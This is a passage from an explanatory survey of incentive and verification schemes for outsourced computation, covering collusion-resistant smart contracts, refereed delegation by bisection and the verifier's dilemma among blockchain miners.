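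Subtracting 0.75 from every payment removes the profit from pure guessing but not from careless work. Suppose the formula has 20 variables and every value of f is equally likely. An exact count then earns 1/12 on average after the subtraction. A worker who tests only 100 random settings and reports the fraction that succeed earns 1/600 less on average. That is about 98% of the full amount for a ten-thousandth of the work, and the worker can use the time saved to move on to the next formula.

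Campanelli and Gennaro therefore proposed a stricter requirement called sequential composability. A worker who spreads the effort of one honest computation over several tasks must not earn noticeably more than an honest worker earns from one task. A protocol meets this requirement if a worker's expected share of the full reward never exceeds the share of the full work they do, apart from a small allowance for luck. To prove that a protocol meets this condition, Campanelli and Gennaro borrow Belenkiy and colleagues' assumption that a worker who does a given fraction of the work has at most about that chance of being right.

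Their protocol treats the task as a circuit of gates with two inputs each. The worker reports the output and the two values that entered the final gate. The client checks that the gate turns those values into that output, picks one of the two at random, and asks about the gate that produced it. After d steps, where d is the circuit's depth, the client reaches the original data and can check the last values directly. It pays R if every check succeeds and nothing otherwise. (If the client had a rival worker to point out which value was wrong, it would not need to choose at random, which is the idea behind bisection.)

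If the output is wrong but its gate passes the check, at least one of the gate's two inputs must also be wrong. The client therefore has at least an even chance of following a wrong value at each step, and in a circuit of depth d it catches the cheat with a probability of at least 2⁻ᵈ. At a depth of 10 this may be only 1 in 1,024, so the client would need about 3,070 repetitions for a 95% chance of catching a cheat. That means checking about 30,700 gates, whereas recomputing the whole circuit would mean evaluating at most 1,023.

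The protocol becomes efficient if the worker must decide which gates to compute before the questions begin. Campanelli and Gennaro suggest that the client enforce this by refusing to pay for slow replies. They also restrict the circuits to regular, layered ones in which every gate takes its inputs from two different gates. In the circuit for one output of the fast Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, about half of the gates are in the first layer, a quarter in the second, and so on. A worker who computes only the first k layers does about 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of the work and goes undetected with probability about 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Pay then roughly matches effort, and a constant number of repetitions is enough for a circuit of any size.

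### Several workers

Hiring more workers lets the client compare their answers. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) assumes that the workers cooperate to maximise their total pay. The workers agree on a strategy in advance but cannot communicate once the questions begin. In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017), each worker instead maximises its own pay.

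The later paper illustrates the second approach with a colouring problem. The client wants to know whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The first worker either answers no or supplies a colouring. The second worker then either approves the colouring or names a link whose two points share a colour, which the client can check by looking up those two colours.

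| First worker | Second worker | First worker's pay | Second worker's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers no | Not asked | $1 | – |
| Supplies a colouring | Approves it | $2 | $1 |
| Supplies a colouring | Names a link that is badly coloured | $0 | $2 |
| Supplies a colouring | Names a link that is correctly coloured | $2 | $0 |

The second worker earns more by judging the colouring correctly, so the first worker, expecting an honest check, supplies a colouring only if it is valid. However, these payments do not account for the cost of searching for one. The first worker can earn $1 by answering no without searching. If a search costs s dollars and a colouring exists with probability q, the client must therefore multiply the payments by at least s/q to cover the search. The scheme also fails if the two workers collude. Together they collect $3 if the second worker approves an invalid colouring,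 but only $2 if the second exposes it and $1 if the first truthfully answers no.

In theory, several workers can solve far harder problems than one can. The classes below are again exact. NEXP contains problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long, and EXP contains those solvable in exponential time. The notation [O(1)] limits the number of questions to a constant, and "poly" limits their length to a polynomial.

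| Cost of a wrong answer, with a budget of 1 | Cooperating workers | Non-cooperating workers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | P^∥NEXP[O(1)] | P^NEXP[O(1)] |
| Polynomially small | P^∥NEXP | P^NEXP |
| Exponentially small | EXP^∥NP | EXP^poly-NEXP |

The two classes in the first row are equal, as are the two in the last. In the middle row, non-cooperating workers can do at least as much as cooperating ones. The client can base each question to non-cooperating workers on earlier answers, whereas a cooperating team might answer one question wrongly to earn more on the next. A cooperating team never needs more than two workers and three rounds, counting each direction of messages as a separate round. Even when a wrong answer must reduce the payment by a constant amount, cooperating workers can settle every question in NEXP, while a single worker can settle only those in PSPACE, which most complexity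 theorists believe is smaller.

### Why clients rarely use these protocols

*Efficient Rational Proofs* identifies two practical barriers. Many protocols require too much time or memory from a weak client, and many assume that a worker will do a long computation for a fraction of a cent. The protocols with the fastest clients and no cryptography cover only certain kinds of problem, so a client can't submit an ordinary program. As late as 2024, Campanelli and colleagues described their aim as narrowing the gap between this research and real applications.

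Their own design removes much of the first barrier, but it competes with validity proofs, which use similar techniques and also stop malicious workers. Its main advantage over them is that the client doesn't have to process all the public data. The core check of a Groth16 validity proof is very quick, but processing about a million items of public data can take the client a thousand times as long. A client with little public data gains much less from giving up protection against malicious workers.

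Scoring rules also create problems that audits do not. Under Brier's rule, a truthful report usually makes the payment uncertain, and only a report of 50% guarantees a fixed amount. A risk-averse worker will therefore move its report towards 50%. For example, if the true fraction is 30% and the worker's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the payment, it will report about 38%.

The worker must also trust the client to choose the test at random. After a truthful report of 30%, the client pays 0.51 if the test succeeds and 0.91 if it fails, so it saves money by picking a test that succeeds. Inasawa and Yasunaga have studied clients who try to pay as little as possible. A smart contract could run the test instead, but it would need a source of randomness that neither side could predict or control. Exchanging many messages with a contract is also awkward. Cryptographers can often remove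 such exchanges by having the worker derive the client's random choices from a hash of the worker's own messages, but Campanelli and colleagues leave open how far this works for rational arguments.

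## Does hiring two workers help if they can collude?

Payment formulas work only for certain problems, but a client can check any repeatable computation by giving it to two workers. The simplest rule is to pay both if their answers match and investigate if they differ. As in the earlier example of two guessers, honesty is then an equilibrium, but so is both giving the same wrong answer, unless the client pays a bonus of more than c for exposing it.

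*Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) points out that two workers can reach the dishonest equilibrium without talking if both give the same obvious guess. Requiring them to submit hashes of the intermediate states as well prevents these accidental matches, but workers who can talk can agree on false hashes as easily as on a false answer.

### The Prisoner's contract

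Dong and colleagues wanted two copies of the computation to be enough, because a third would usually cancel the savings from outsourcing. By their 2017 figures, renting two copies of a company's computing from Amazon cost between 61% and 99% of what the company would spend on its own machines. Three copies cost well over 100% for all but the smallest company they considered.

Under the Prisoner's contract, each worker locks up a deposit D in a smart contract. The client locks up a reward r for each worker, plus the fee h that a trusted third party charges to rerun the task. If the answers match, both workers receive r and recover their deposits. If they differ, the third party reruns the task, and any worker whose answer was wrong or missing loses its deposit. If only one worker was right, it receives r plus a bonus of D − h, the other worker's deposit minus the third party's fee. If the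 client neither pays nor raises a dispute by a final deadline, the contract pays every worker who delivered an answer.

Suppose the two workers have agreed on a wrong answer. Keeping to the agreement earns each of them r. A worker who secretly computes the right answer instead earns r − c + D − h. Betrayal therefore pays if

D > c + h.

Take r = 12 and c = 10, as before, and h = 30. (Dong and colleagues assume that h exceeds 2r, since otherwise the client would hire the third party.) The deposit must then be more than 40. With D = 50, one worker's payoffs are as follows.

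| This worker's choice | The other computes | The other submits the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2 | 22 |
| Submit the agreed wrong answer | −50 | 12 |

Computing pays more in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy. Each worker would earn 12 if both cheated and only 2 if both were honest, but neither can trust the other to cheat. The contract is named after the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure. If one worker cheats, its deposit covers the bonus and the third party's fee, and the client pays 12 for a correct answer instead of 24.

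### The Colluder's contract

The dilemma disappears if the workers can bind each other to their agreement, and Dong and colleagues show that they can do this with a second, secret smart contract. One worker, the ringleader, offers the other, the follower, a bribe b for submitting an agreed wrong answer. Each also locks up a side deposit t. If only one worker breaks the deal, that worker forfeits t to the other, and if it was the ringleader, the follower also collects the bribe. The bribe must be smaller than c. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023), a later protocol with the same side contract, explains that the ringleader would otherwise gain nothing from colluding.

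With a bribe of 4 and side deposits of 70, the payoffs become these, with the ringleader's first in each cell.

| | Follower computes | Follower submits the agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ringleader computes | 2, 2 | −52, 24 |
| Ringleader submits the agreed answer | 20, −48 | 8, 16 |

Both workers now do best by cheating, and both gain by signing. A side deposit just above D − c − h, which is 10 here, would already make mutual cheating an equilibrium. Dong and colleagues require more, namely

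t > r − c + 2D − h − b,

which is 68 in the example. At that level the follower does best by keeping the deal whatever the ringleader does, and the ringleader, knowing this, keeps it too. Collusion is then the only equilibrium.

### The Traitor's contract

The client could offer a larger bonus for honesty, but the workers could then make larger side deposits. The Traitor's contract avoids this escalation by paying the follower to report the deal while appearing to keep it.

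1. The ringleader signs the Colluder's contract and pays in its money.
2. Before signing, the follower reports the deal to the client. The two sign a Traitor's contract, in which the follower deposits h and the client deposits r + 2D − h.
3. The follower signs the Colluder's contract and submits the agreed wrong answer under the Prisoner's contract. It gives the client the right answer separately, under the Traitor's contract.
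4. The client calls the third party, which finds both of the main answers wrong. Both workers lose their deposits of D, but the follower recovers h and receives the client's r + 2D − h.

The follower has done what the side deal required, so it keeps its side deposit and collects the bribe. In the example, it loses 50, receives 82 from the client and 4 from the ringleader, and spends 10 on computing, for a profit of 26. The next table compares this profit with those from its other responses, assuming the ringleader submits the agreed answer if the follower accepts its offer.

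| Follower's response to the offer | Follower's payoff | Ringleader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, after which both compute | 2 | 2 |
| Join and keep the deal | 16 | 8 |
| Join, then openly submit the right answer | −48 | 20 |
| Join, report it and give the client the right answer | 26 | −54 |

A worker earns D − c − h more by reporting the collusion than by staying loyal to it, so a deposit that makes betrayal profitable under the Prisoner's contract also makes reporting profitable here. The client can afford the reward because it collects both workers' deposits. It receives 100 and pays the follower 82 and the third party 30, so the answer costs it 12. A worker who reports collusion when both workers are honest loses h. The client offers the contract only to the first worker who reports.

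A ringleader who foresees all this never proposes a deal. Dong and colleagues prove that, under the conditions above on D, b and t, the game with all three contracts has a unique sequential equilibrium, in which nobody colludes, both workers compute, and the third party never has to act.

They also argue that a further side deal could not help the workers, because once the third party steps in, a worker's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. That is true of the payments in the client's contracts, but a side contract could change the total by destroying both side deposits and the bribe whenever the third party rejects two matching answers. A follower who reported the deal would then end up with −48 instead of 26, and would again do better by staying loyal. The proof excludes such a clause by assuming that money moves only among the parties.

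Running the Prisoner's contract on Ethereum in 2017 cost $0.65 without a dispute and $0.88 with one, and the Traitor's contract cost another $0.53. These figures depend on that year's fees and on an ether price of about $87. Locking up capital costs more, since a worker with many clients must keep a separate deposit for every task in progress.

The smart contract holds the money, but the scheme still needs a third party who can rerun the whole task and whom the workers expect to judge fairly. It also assumes that the client is honest, even though the client keeps 2D − h (70 in the example) if the workers give different answers and the third party finds both wrong.

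### A referee that cannot rerun the task

Kong and colleagues remove the need for such a powerful outsider. In their minimal refereed mechanism, the client acts as referee and needs only enough computing power to check a tiny part of the task.

Suppose a program takes T steps and uses S units of memory. Each worker builds a Merkle tree over a table of the memory's contents after every step, then privately sends the client its answer, the number of steps and the root of the tree. If the two reports match, the client pays both workers without checking anything. If the roots differ, the client follows the two trees down to the first entry on which the workers disagree and checks it, as the next section explains. Finding and checking that entry takes time and memory proportional to log S + log T. For a trillion steps and a million units of memory, the tree has only about 60 levels.

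The workers do most of the extra work. Each step changes only a small part of memory, so a worker can update the tree by recomputing about log S hashes, or 20 in this example. Honest work therefore takes about log S times as much effort as the computation alone, and the client must pay for it. A client with many programs can nearly halve what it pays by giving most of them to one worker instead of two.

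The payments recreate the prisoner's dilemma without requiring deposits. Suppose the computation and its hashes cost 10, and answering the referee's questions costs almost nothing. The client pays each worker 11 if the reports match. After a dispute, it pays 22 to a worker who passes its checks and nothing to one who fails. Two workers who submit the same wrong report earn 11 each, but if one of them does the computation instead, that worker earns 22 − 10 = 12. If the other worker is honest, a worker earns 11 − 10 = 1 by computing honestly and nothing by submitting a wrong report.

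Kong and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments and a secure hash function, both workers report honestly in every Nash equilibrium. However, honesty is not a dominant strategy, because a worker who knows that its partner will stop after 1,000 steps and submit an unfinished result can win the dispute by running 1,001. This doesn't produce a dishonest equilibrium, because the partner would then do better by computing honestly.

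The result holds even if the workers talk to each other, but not if they can make an enforceable side deal. In the example, a worker gains only 1 by betraying a shared wrong report, so a side deposit of 2 would be enough to keep both workers to the deal. The mechanism has no counterpart to the Traitor's contract.

### Copied answers

When workers submit answers to a public ledger, the second worker can also read the first one's answer and repeat it without computing anything.

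With the Prisoner's contract payoffs above, the second worker earns 12 by copying the first worker's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Computing earns the second worker 2 if the first answer is right and 22 if it is wrong. If the second worker always copied, the first could safely guess, but if the first always guessed, the second would do better to compute. In the mixed equilibrium, the first worker guesses half the time and the second computes 16% of the time, so the client accepts a wrong answer on about 42% of tasks. The first worker guesses with probability c/(D − h), so a deposit of 1,030 would reduce guessing to 1% of tasks, but no deposit would eliminate it.

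*Smart Contracts for Incentivized Outsourcing of Computation* (Küpçü and Safavi-Naini, 2021) shows that copying defeats all earlier incentive schemes with proofs of correctness once a smart contract runs them automatically. Dong and colleagues' implementation has some protection because it keeps the client involved. Workers publish only commitments to their answers and reveal the answers privately to the client, so a worker who copies a commitment cannot show what it contains. A contract that must compare the answers itself has no such private channel.

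Küpçü and Safavi-Naini's remedy takes a system of rewards, fines and bounties and adds two lightweight checks on the workers' responses. They prove that the resulting game has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both workers compute. In an interview that ChainCatcher republished as *Incentivized Outsourcing of Smart Contracts and Verifiable Computing Systems* (2023), Safavi-Naini said that the analysis used estimates of blockchain parameters that may be hard to obtain in practice. She also described the extension to more than two workers as an open question.

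*Delegate* (Biçer and Küpçü, 2026) presents a protocol for several workers and proves it secure against coalitions. The protocol uses commitments to block copying, whereas earlier designs only made copying unprofitable. A simple commitment would not be enough, because a copier could publish the same hash and then wait for the other worker to reveal its contents. One standard defence is to require each worker to include its identity in what it hashes, so that a copied hash is invalid.

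### When a second worker is worth the wage

Even without copying or collusion, two workers cost twice as much as one. A client can avoid most of the extra cost by duplicating only a random selection of tasks. *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion* (Khouzani, Pham and Cid, 2014) starts from a scheme in which the client fines both workers whenever their answers differ. If the workers cannot communicate and hashes rule out lucky guesses, the client needs to duplicate only a share c/(2D + c) of tasks. With c = 10 and D = 50, that share is 9%, and the average price of a task is 10.9 if the client pays workers just their costs.

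The saving from duplicating only some tasks at random depends on the workers not knowing which ones are duplicated. If they can find out, they will compute those tasks and guess the rest, so random duplication does not deter guessing unless the client also audits some of the unduplicated tasks.

Collusion is more damaging. The client might try to make it less profitable than honesty by auditing some matching answers. Khouzani and colleagues prove that a client who relies on these audits should never hire a second worker. Two colluding workers behave like one, so the client could dismiss one, audit the other just as often and save a wage.

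Bounties change this result because they give each worker a reason to break the agreement. Suppose an audit costs the client 30, the largest fine it can enforce is 10, and it can afford a bounty of 60 for a worker who is right when the other is wrong. To keep a single worker honest, the client must audit half the tasks, and the total cost is 25 per task. Two workers cost 20 per task, and the client audits nothing as long as their answers match. It must still be able to audit a third of all tasks, or the workers will not believe the offer of a bounty. This assumes that the client pays neither worker when their answers differ and it doesn't audit.

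The second worker is worth hiring here only because the fine is small and audits are expensive. If the enforceable fine is at least the cost of an audit minus c, and the client can arrange enough audits, one worker is cheaper. The deposits in Dong and colleagues' contracts are always large enough, because they must exceed c + h. In their setting, with the numbers used above, a single worker with a deposit of 50 would stay honest if the same third party audited 16% of tasks. That would cost the client about 16.8 per task, compared with 24 for two workers. Paying the second wage of 12 frees the third party from regular work, which is useful if it has little spare capacity.

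Large bounties also let workers who can make binding promises profit by arranging for one to be right and the other wrong, then sharing the bounty. With a bounty of 60 and a fine of 10, a staged dispute that the client audits earns them 40 after the cost of doing the computation once. Khouzani and colleagues leave enforceable side deals to future research. This scheme doesn't work under the Prisoner's contract, because the bonus is always smaller than the deposit the other worker loses.

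Malicious workers do not respond to any of these payments. If a third of workers are malicious and coordinate their answers, two workers chosen at random will both be malicious about 11% of the time. A client relying only on unanimous answers would need seven workers to bring that risk below 0.1%. Küpçü's *Incentivized outsourced computation resistant to malicious contractors* (2015) combines incentives for the rational majority with protection against the rest. It reports 99.9% correct results with 33% malicious workers, at a cost only about 3% higher than running the job locally.

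### Workers who trust each other

Dong and colleagues' contracts create distrust between the workers, so they depend on being able to undermine the workers' trust in each other. *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market* (2020) objects that the contracts do not address workers who can trust each other without a contract.

Two firms that often share tasks are one such case. Under the Prisoner's contract in the example, betraying an informal agreement earns a firm an extra 10 once, but if the other firm then refuses to collude again, the betrayer loses 10 on every later task they share. Keeping the agreement therefore pays if the chance of another shared task is always at least 50%. Raising the deposit to 500 increases the required chance to 98%, and pairing workers at random from a large pool makes repeat pairings rarer. Dong and colleagues analyse only a single task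 and leave repeated dealings to later work.

If one firm owns both workers, no deposit creates a conflict between them, just as the bounty in the earlier example failed against a Sybil attack. Here the firm earns 10 more from two matching guesses than from submitting one computation twice. It would lose 28 by submitting one right and one wrong answer, or by reporting itself under the Traitor's contract, so it will guess.

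The client can deter this only by having someone audit matching answers. An audit rate of 8% is enough, because a false answer puts two rewards and two deposits at risk. The client then pays about 26.4 per task. A single worker with the same total deposit of 100 would need audits on 9% of tasks, but the client would pay about 14.7 per task.

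## How can a weak referee settle a dispute over a long computation?

In Kong and colleagues' mechanism, the client can settle a dispute between two workers by checking one tiny part of the task. This is an example of refereed delegation, in which a client gives a task to several workers and a referee with little computing power finds out which of them is right. The workers must narrow their disagreement to a single step, doing nearly all of the searching themselves, and the referee then carries out that step.

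### From refereed games to outsourced programs

The idea comes from complexity theory. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1988), in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, studied a weak verifier who consults an all-powerful adviser over lines that an enemy can partly corrupt. They proved that a polynomial-time verifier can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE this way. Reitwiessner (2016), in *From Smart Contracts to Courts with not so Smart Judges*, retells the result as a trial in which a judge of limited ability plays two lawyers off against each other, knowing that at least one is honest.

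Suppose two chess experts disagree about whether White can force a win from a given position. The referee asks the expert who says yes for White's move, asks the other for Black's reply, and continues until the game ends. An expert who is right and plays perfectly cannot lose, so the referee learns who was right while knowing only the rules of chess.

Complexity theorists call such contests refereed games. Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that a referee can decide any problem in PSPACE with one round of private questions to two competing provers, whereas with a single prover it needs many rounds (recounted in Kol and Raz, 2014, *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*). With two competing provers and polynomially many rounds, the referee can decide every problem in EXP.

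These provers have unlimited computing power, which the chess experts would also need. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, adapted the idea to ordinary computers. In their protocol, an honest worker only has to run the client's program and answer questions about the run. Unlike a majority vote, the protocol gives the client the right answer as long as one worker is honest. They also built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, called Quin, and tested it on commercial cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round protocol that needs no assumption about hash functions but works only for computations that a shallow circuit can perform.

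Blockchain researchers later rediscovered the main protocol. Reitwießner described it in February 2016, remarking that it was probably not new, and Jain and colleagues published a version that June. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), who introduced TrueBit in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, credit Canetti, Riva and Rothblum with the idea and say they discovered it independently.

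### Bisection

Suppose a worker posts an answer and a challenger disputes it. Both have run the same program on the same input for t steps, and both can give the machine's complete state, including its memory, after any step. A Merkle root condenses each state into one hash. In Teutsch and Reitwießner's version, the dispute then proceeds as follows.

1. The worker posts the Merkle roots of k states, evenly spaced over the disputed range and ending with its last state.
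2. The challenger compares them with its own roots and names the first one that differs.
3. The referee checks only that the worker posted k roots and that the challenger named one of them. The range shrinks to the steps between the named root and the one before it.
4. The two sides repeat this until the range is one step long. The worker then reveals the few parts of memory that the step reads or changes, with Merkle paths to prove them, and the referee executes the step.

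In later rounds, the last root must be the one the challenger has just rejected. Otherwise, a worker about to be caught could switch to correct roots halfway through, and the challenger would have no incorrect root to name.

With k = 2, the procedure is a binary search, usually called bisection. For example, a worker might go wrong at step 11 of a 16-step program.

| Round | Disputed range | Worker posts roots for | Challenger rejects |
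|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 16 | 8 and 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 to 16 | 12 and 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 to 12 | 10 and 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 to 12 | 11 and 12 | 11 |

The two sides now agree on the state after step 10 but disagree on the state after step 11. The referee executes step 11 and finds that the worker's root is wrong.

Executing one step takes little computation because it accesses only a few memory locations. Reitwiessner points out that the hashes alongside the Merkle path are the same before and after the step. So the referee can insert the new value, recompute the root using the same hashes and compare it with the root the worker posted.

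### Why an honest side wins

Suppose first that the worker's answer is wrong and the challenger is honest. The starting state is correct, because the program and its input determine it, and the final state is wrong. Whenever the challenger names the first incorrect root, the root before it is correct, so each new range also starts with a correct state and ends with a wrong one. When the range is down to one step, the worker loses, because carrying out that step correctly doesn't produce the root it posted.

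Inventing roots during the dispute does not help the worker. A false history might return to the correct state and then leave it again, but at least one step must go from a correct state to a wrong one, and the search always ends at such a step.

If instead the worker is honest and the challenger is lying, every root the worker posts is correct, so the last step will pass the referee's test whichever root the challenger names. An honest party therefore only needs to report its own run accurately.

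When both sides are wrong, the outcome depends on where they disagree. Suppose the worker made a mistake at step 11, but a careless challenger rejects its correct root for step 5. The search then ends at a step that the worker performed correctly, and the worker wins despite its wrong answer. A worker that loses a dispute must therefore have made a mistake, but a win shows only that the challenger disputed a step the worker had performed correctly.

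The argument works only if the hashes don't collide. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe how a worker could exploit two consecutive false states whose roots happened to equal the correct ones. The challenger would accept both roots, and the referee would confirm that the first false state led properly to the second. With 256-bit hashes, an accidental collision becomes likely only after about 2¹²⁸ hashes. Posting complete states instead of roots removes the danger but takes far more space.

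The proof also assumes that one side is honest, but the workers in this field want money. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, observe that such protocols often seem to keep their guarantees when both sides are strategic and have opposed goals. They extend the method to a client who must choose the more accurate of two machine-learning models when testing each prediction takes an expensive experiment. In the simplest version, both sides report the results of all the experiments. If the reports differ, the client runs one of the disputed experiments and accepts all the results from the side that reported it correctly.

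### Rounds and data

Each round divides the range by k, so a dispute over t steps takes log t / log k rounds, rounded up. In each round the worker posts k hashes and the challenger replies with a number of about log₂ k bits. The table applies this to a program of 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion) with 256-bit hashes. A 4 GHz processor completing one step per cycle would run it in under five minutes. The last column assumes each side may take an hour for each message.

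| Roots per round (k) | Rounds | Roots and replies | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 2.6 kilobytes | 80 hours |
| 4 | 20 | 2.6 kilobytes | 40 hours |
| 32 | 8 | 8.2 kilobytes | 16 hours |
| 1,024 | 4 | 131 kilobytes | 8 hours |

Sending four roots per round instead of two halves the number of rounds and doubles the data in each, so the total amount of data stays the same. Beyond four, the worker can reduce the number of rounds only by sending more data in total, which is expensive on a blockchain. The capacity of a single block eventually limits k, the number of roots per round.

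The final step adds a fixed amount of data. By Teutsch and Reitwießner's formula, the proofs for a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory are about 4.5 kilobytes, more than all the roots in a dispute with k = 2. Reitwießner suggests shrinking them by having the two sides run another binary search along the disputed Merkle path. The referee then evaluates only one hash, but this adds about ten rounds.

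With this extra search, his formula gives about 47 rounds, or about 25 minutes on Ethereum, for a dispute over five seconds' work on a 4 GHz computer with 5 gigabytes of memory. He estimated 55 rounds, or about half an hour, because he took the 20 billion steps to be about 2⁴³ instead of about 2³⁴.

The workers have to do more computation than the referee. Kong and colleagues' workers must hash every state before anyone has objected, but if the dispute protocol starts only after a challenge, the two sides can compute roots on request. With k = 2, a party that keeps a copy of the state at the start of the disputed range has to rerun only half of that range in each round. Over all 40 rounds, this adds up to less than one more run of the program, plus hashing the memory 40 times. Reitwiessner also proposes treating a call to a computationally heavy function as a single step. The two sides examine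 its internal steps only if they disagree about what it returned.

In Jain and colleagues' general protocol, the challenger, rather than the worker, posts the intermediate states in full. Suppose a task with an input of length n takes n³ steps, and the challenger posts √n states each round. The dispute then lasts about six rounds, however large n is. But with an input of a million symbols, the challenger has to put about a thousand complete copies of the machine's memory on public record in each round.

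### A two-round dispute over matrix multiplication

Some tasks have enough structure to need no search. Jain and colleagues give the example of a worker who claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Each entry of C is a sum of n products, formed from a row of A and a column of B.

In the first round, the challenger names one entry of C that it claims is wrong and posts the running totals, starting at 0, that lead to its own value for that entry. In the second, the worker must point to a step where the challenger's totals don't add up. The referee checks only that step, which takes one multiplication and one addition. The worker wins if the step is wrong, and otherwise the challenger wins.

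For the row (2, 1, 3) and the column (4, 5, 2), the products are 8, 5 and 6, so the entry should be 19. If the worker claimed 21, the challenger posts the running totals 0, 8, 13, 19. The worker can't find a mistake in them, so the worker loses. If the worker correctly claimed 19, a dishonest challenger has to post running totals that end at a different number, such as 0, 8, 15, 21. The worker points to the second product, the referee computes 8 + 1 × 5 = 13, not 15, and the challenger loses.

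Multiplying two matrices with a thousand rows and columns each takes a billion products by the standard method. In a dispute, the challenger posts 1,001 numbers and the referee computes one product. The challenger still has to find a wrong entry, but it can check whether one exists without multiplying the matrices in full. Jain and colleagues suggest using Freivalds' test, a randomised check whose running time for n × n matrices grows with n² rather than n³. They also devised two-round disputes for sorting a list and for finding the elements that two sets share.

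### When the procedure works

The program must be exactly repeatable, because rounding differences could make an honest party lose a dispute, just as they spoil audits that compare hashes. Jain and colleagues' matrix multiplication example avoids this problem because it uses a finite field, where arithmetic is exact, but neural networks usually use inexact arithmetic.

The number of steps needs a limit that everyone knows in advance. Without one, a worker could claim the result of a run too long for anybody to repeat, and nobody would know how many rounds a dispute might take. Teutsch and Reitwießner warn that a dispute can be infeasible even when the task itself is feasible, because the dispute involves much more work.

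Challengers also need the program and its input. Without all of the input, they cannot compute any root, so a worker who withheld data could post any answer. TrueBit's design assumes that the instructions are already on the blockchain when the dispute begins.

Deadlines are necessary because the losing side would otherwise stop replying. A party that misses a deadline forfeits the dispute, which gives its opponent a reason to interfere with its messages. Reitwießner worried that an attacker could fill the blockchain with unrelated transactions until the honest side ran out of time. He considered letting other people step in for a party that had gone silent, but an attacker could then step in for the honest side and lose on purpose. Teutsch and Reitwießner assume nobody can censor individual transactions. They argue that Ethereum miners cannot easily tell what a transaction will do without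 executing it.

### A smart contract as referee

In Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's protocol, the client is the referee, so the workers have to trust the party that owes them money. *Verifiable Computation using Smart Contracts* (Nabi, 2020) presents a 2019 design in which a smart contract is the referee. The contract collects answers from two cloud companies and settles the dispute if they differ, so the companies don't have to trust the client. The design assumes that one company may be malicious and the other is rational.

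Moving the protocol onto a blockchain unchanged would have made it unsafe. The protocol accepts matching answers without further checks, so the slower company could copy the faster company's answer.

The remedy is to question both companies even when they agree. Each submits its answer, the number of steps, and a Merkle root over a table of the machine's states. If these all match, the contract asks each company to open a different entry in the table. A company that only copied the root doesn't know any of the entries, and it can't copy its rival's response because it has to open a different one. This adds an exchange to every task, including undisputed ones, and doesn't prevent companies from sharing their tables with each other. A 2024 follow-up, *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts*, extends the approach to any number of servers and proves its protocols secure in a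 standard cryptographic framework.

Under Jain and colleagues' rules, both sides lock up deposits, and the winner and the client split the loser's deposit equally. They set the deposit at a minimum of four times the larger of the network fees and the cost of computing. If the fees are 3 and the computing costs 10, the deposit is at least 40, and a successful challenger receives at least 20 after spending 13. Reitwiessner would also withhold part of the loser's deposit from the winner, so that a dishonest worker loses money if it challenges itself under another name.

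These payments reward a challenger only for finding an error. A challenger who repeats the computation and finds the answer correct has spent 10 and receives nothing. Jain and colleagues assume that either one diligent participant will check each answer in full anyway, or a fixed share of participants will each check a part. Teutsch and Reitwießner call even one such volunteer unrealistic, because most likely nobody in a large public system will loyally donate computing time.

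## Why would anyone check work that is almost always right?

A weak referee can settle a dispute only if someone has checked the answer and objected. Suppose verifiers earn money only by catching errors. If they always check, workers have no reason to cheat, so the verifiers find no errors and lose money on checking. They then stop checking, so workers can cheat without being caught. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this problem the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*.

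They were writing about miners, who compete to add the next block of transactions to a blockchain. Ethereum, which relied on miners at the time, required every miner to check every transaction but paid only the one who added the block. Jain and colleagues explain that when a transaction takes a long time to check, skipping the check gives a miner a head start on the next block. But if the transaction is invalid and other miners reject it, everything built on it is worthless. A miner's best choice therefore depends on how many of the others are checking. Jain and colleagues assume that most miners will check something for free if it takes very little work, so they designed disputes to leave miners only tiny steps to verify.

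### The Bitcoin fork of July 2015

On 4 July 2015 a stricter rule for Bitcoin blocks took effect, after miners had signalled support for it in 950 of the last 1,000 blocks. A small miner that had not upgraded its software soon produced a block that broke the rule. Miners with roughly half of the network's computing power had said they would enforce the rule, but they were extending the chain without fully checking it and built on the bad block. Their invalid branch grew to six blocks and lasted an hour and 40 minutes. A second invalid branch, of three blocks, followed the next evening. The miners involved lost more than $50,000 in income.

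Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, explained the miners' reasons on the developers' mailing list. The short header of a new block often reached miners seconds or tens of seconds before they could download and check the whole block. Profit margins were thin, so starting on the next block immediately made a big difference to a miner's income.

This practice is called SPV mining. Wilcox (2015), in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, pointed out that it leaves no trace until somebody builds on an invalid block, so nobody can tell how many miners are doing it. He also described how a miner could exploit it by deliberately including an invalid transaction in a block. The attacker would give up that block's reward, but would win a larger share of the valid blocks while the miners who don't check extend a worthless branch.

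The miners in July 2015 skipped checks that earned them nothing, as the dilemma predicts, although they did so to save time rather than computing costs, and the bad block was an accident, not a theft.

### One worker and one verifier

A small game shows how often cheating should occur. The verifier pays v to check a claim and earns a bounty B for catching a false one. A worker who makes a false claim gains G if the verifier misses it and loses a deposit D if the verifier catches it. The table gives the verifier's payoff first, then the worker's gain or loss compared with honest work.

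| | Worker is honest | Worker cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | −v, 0 | B − v, −D |
| Verifier doesn't check | 0, 0 | 0, G |

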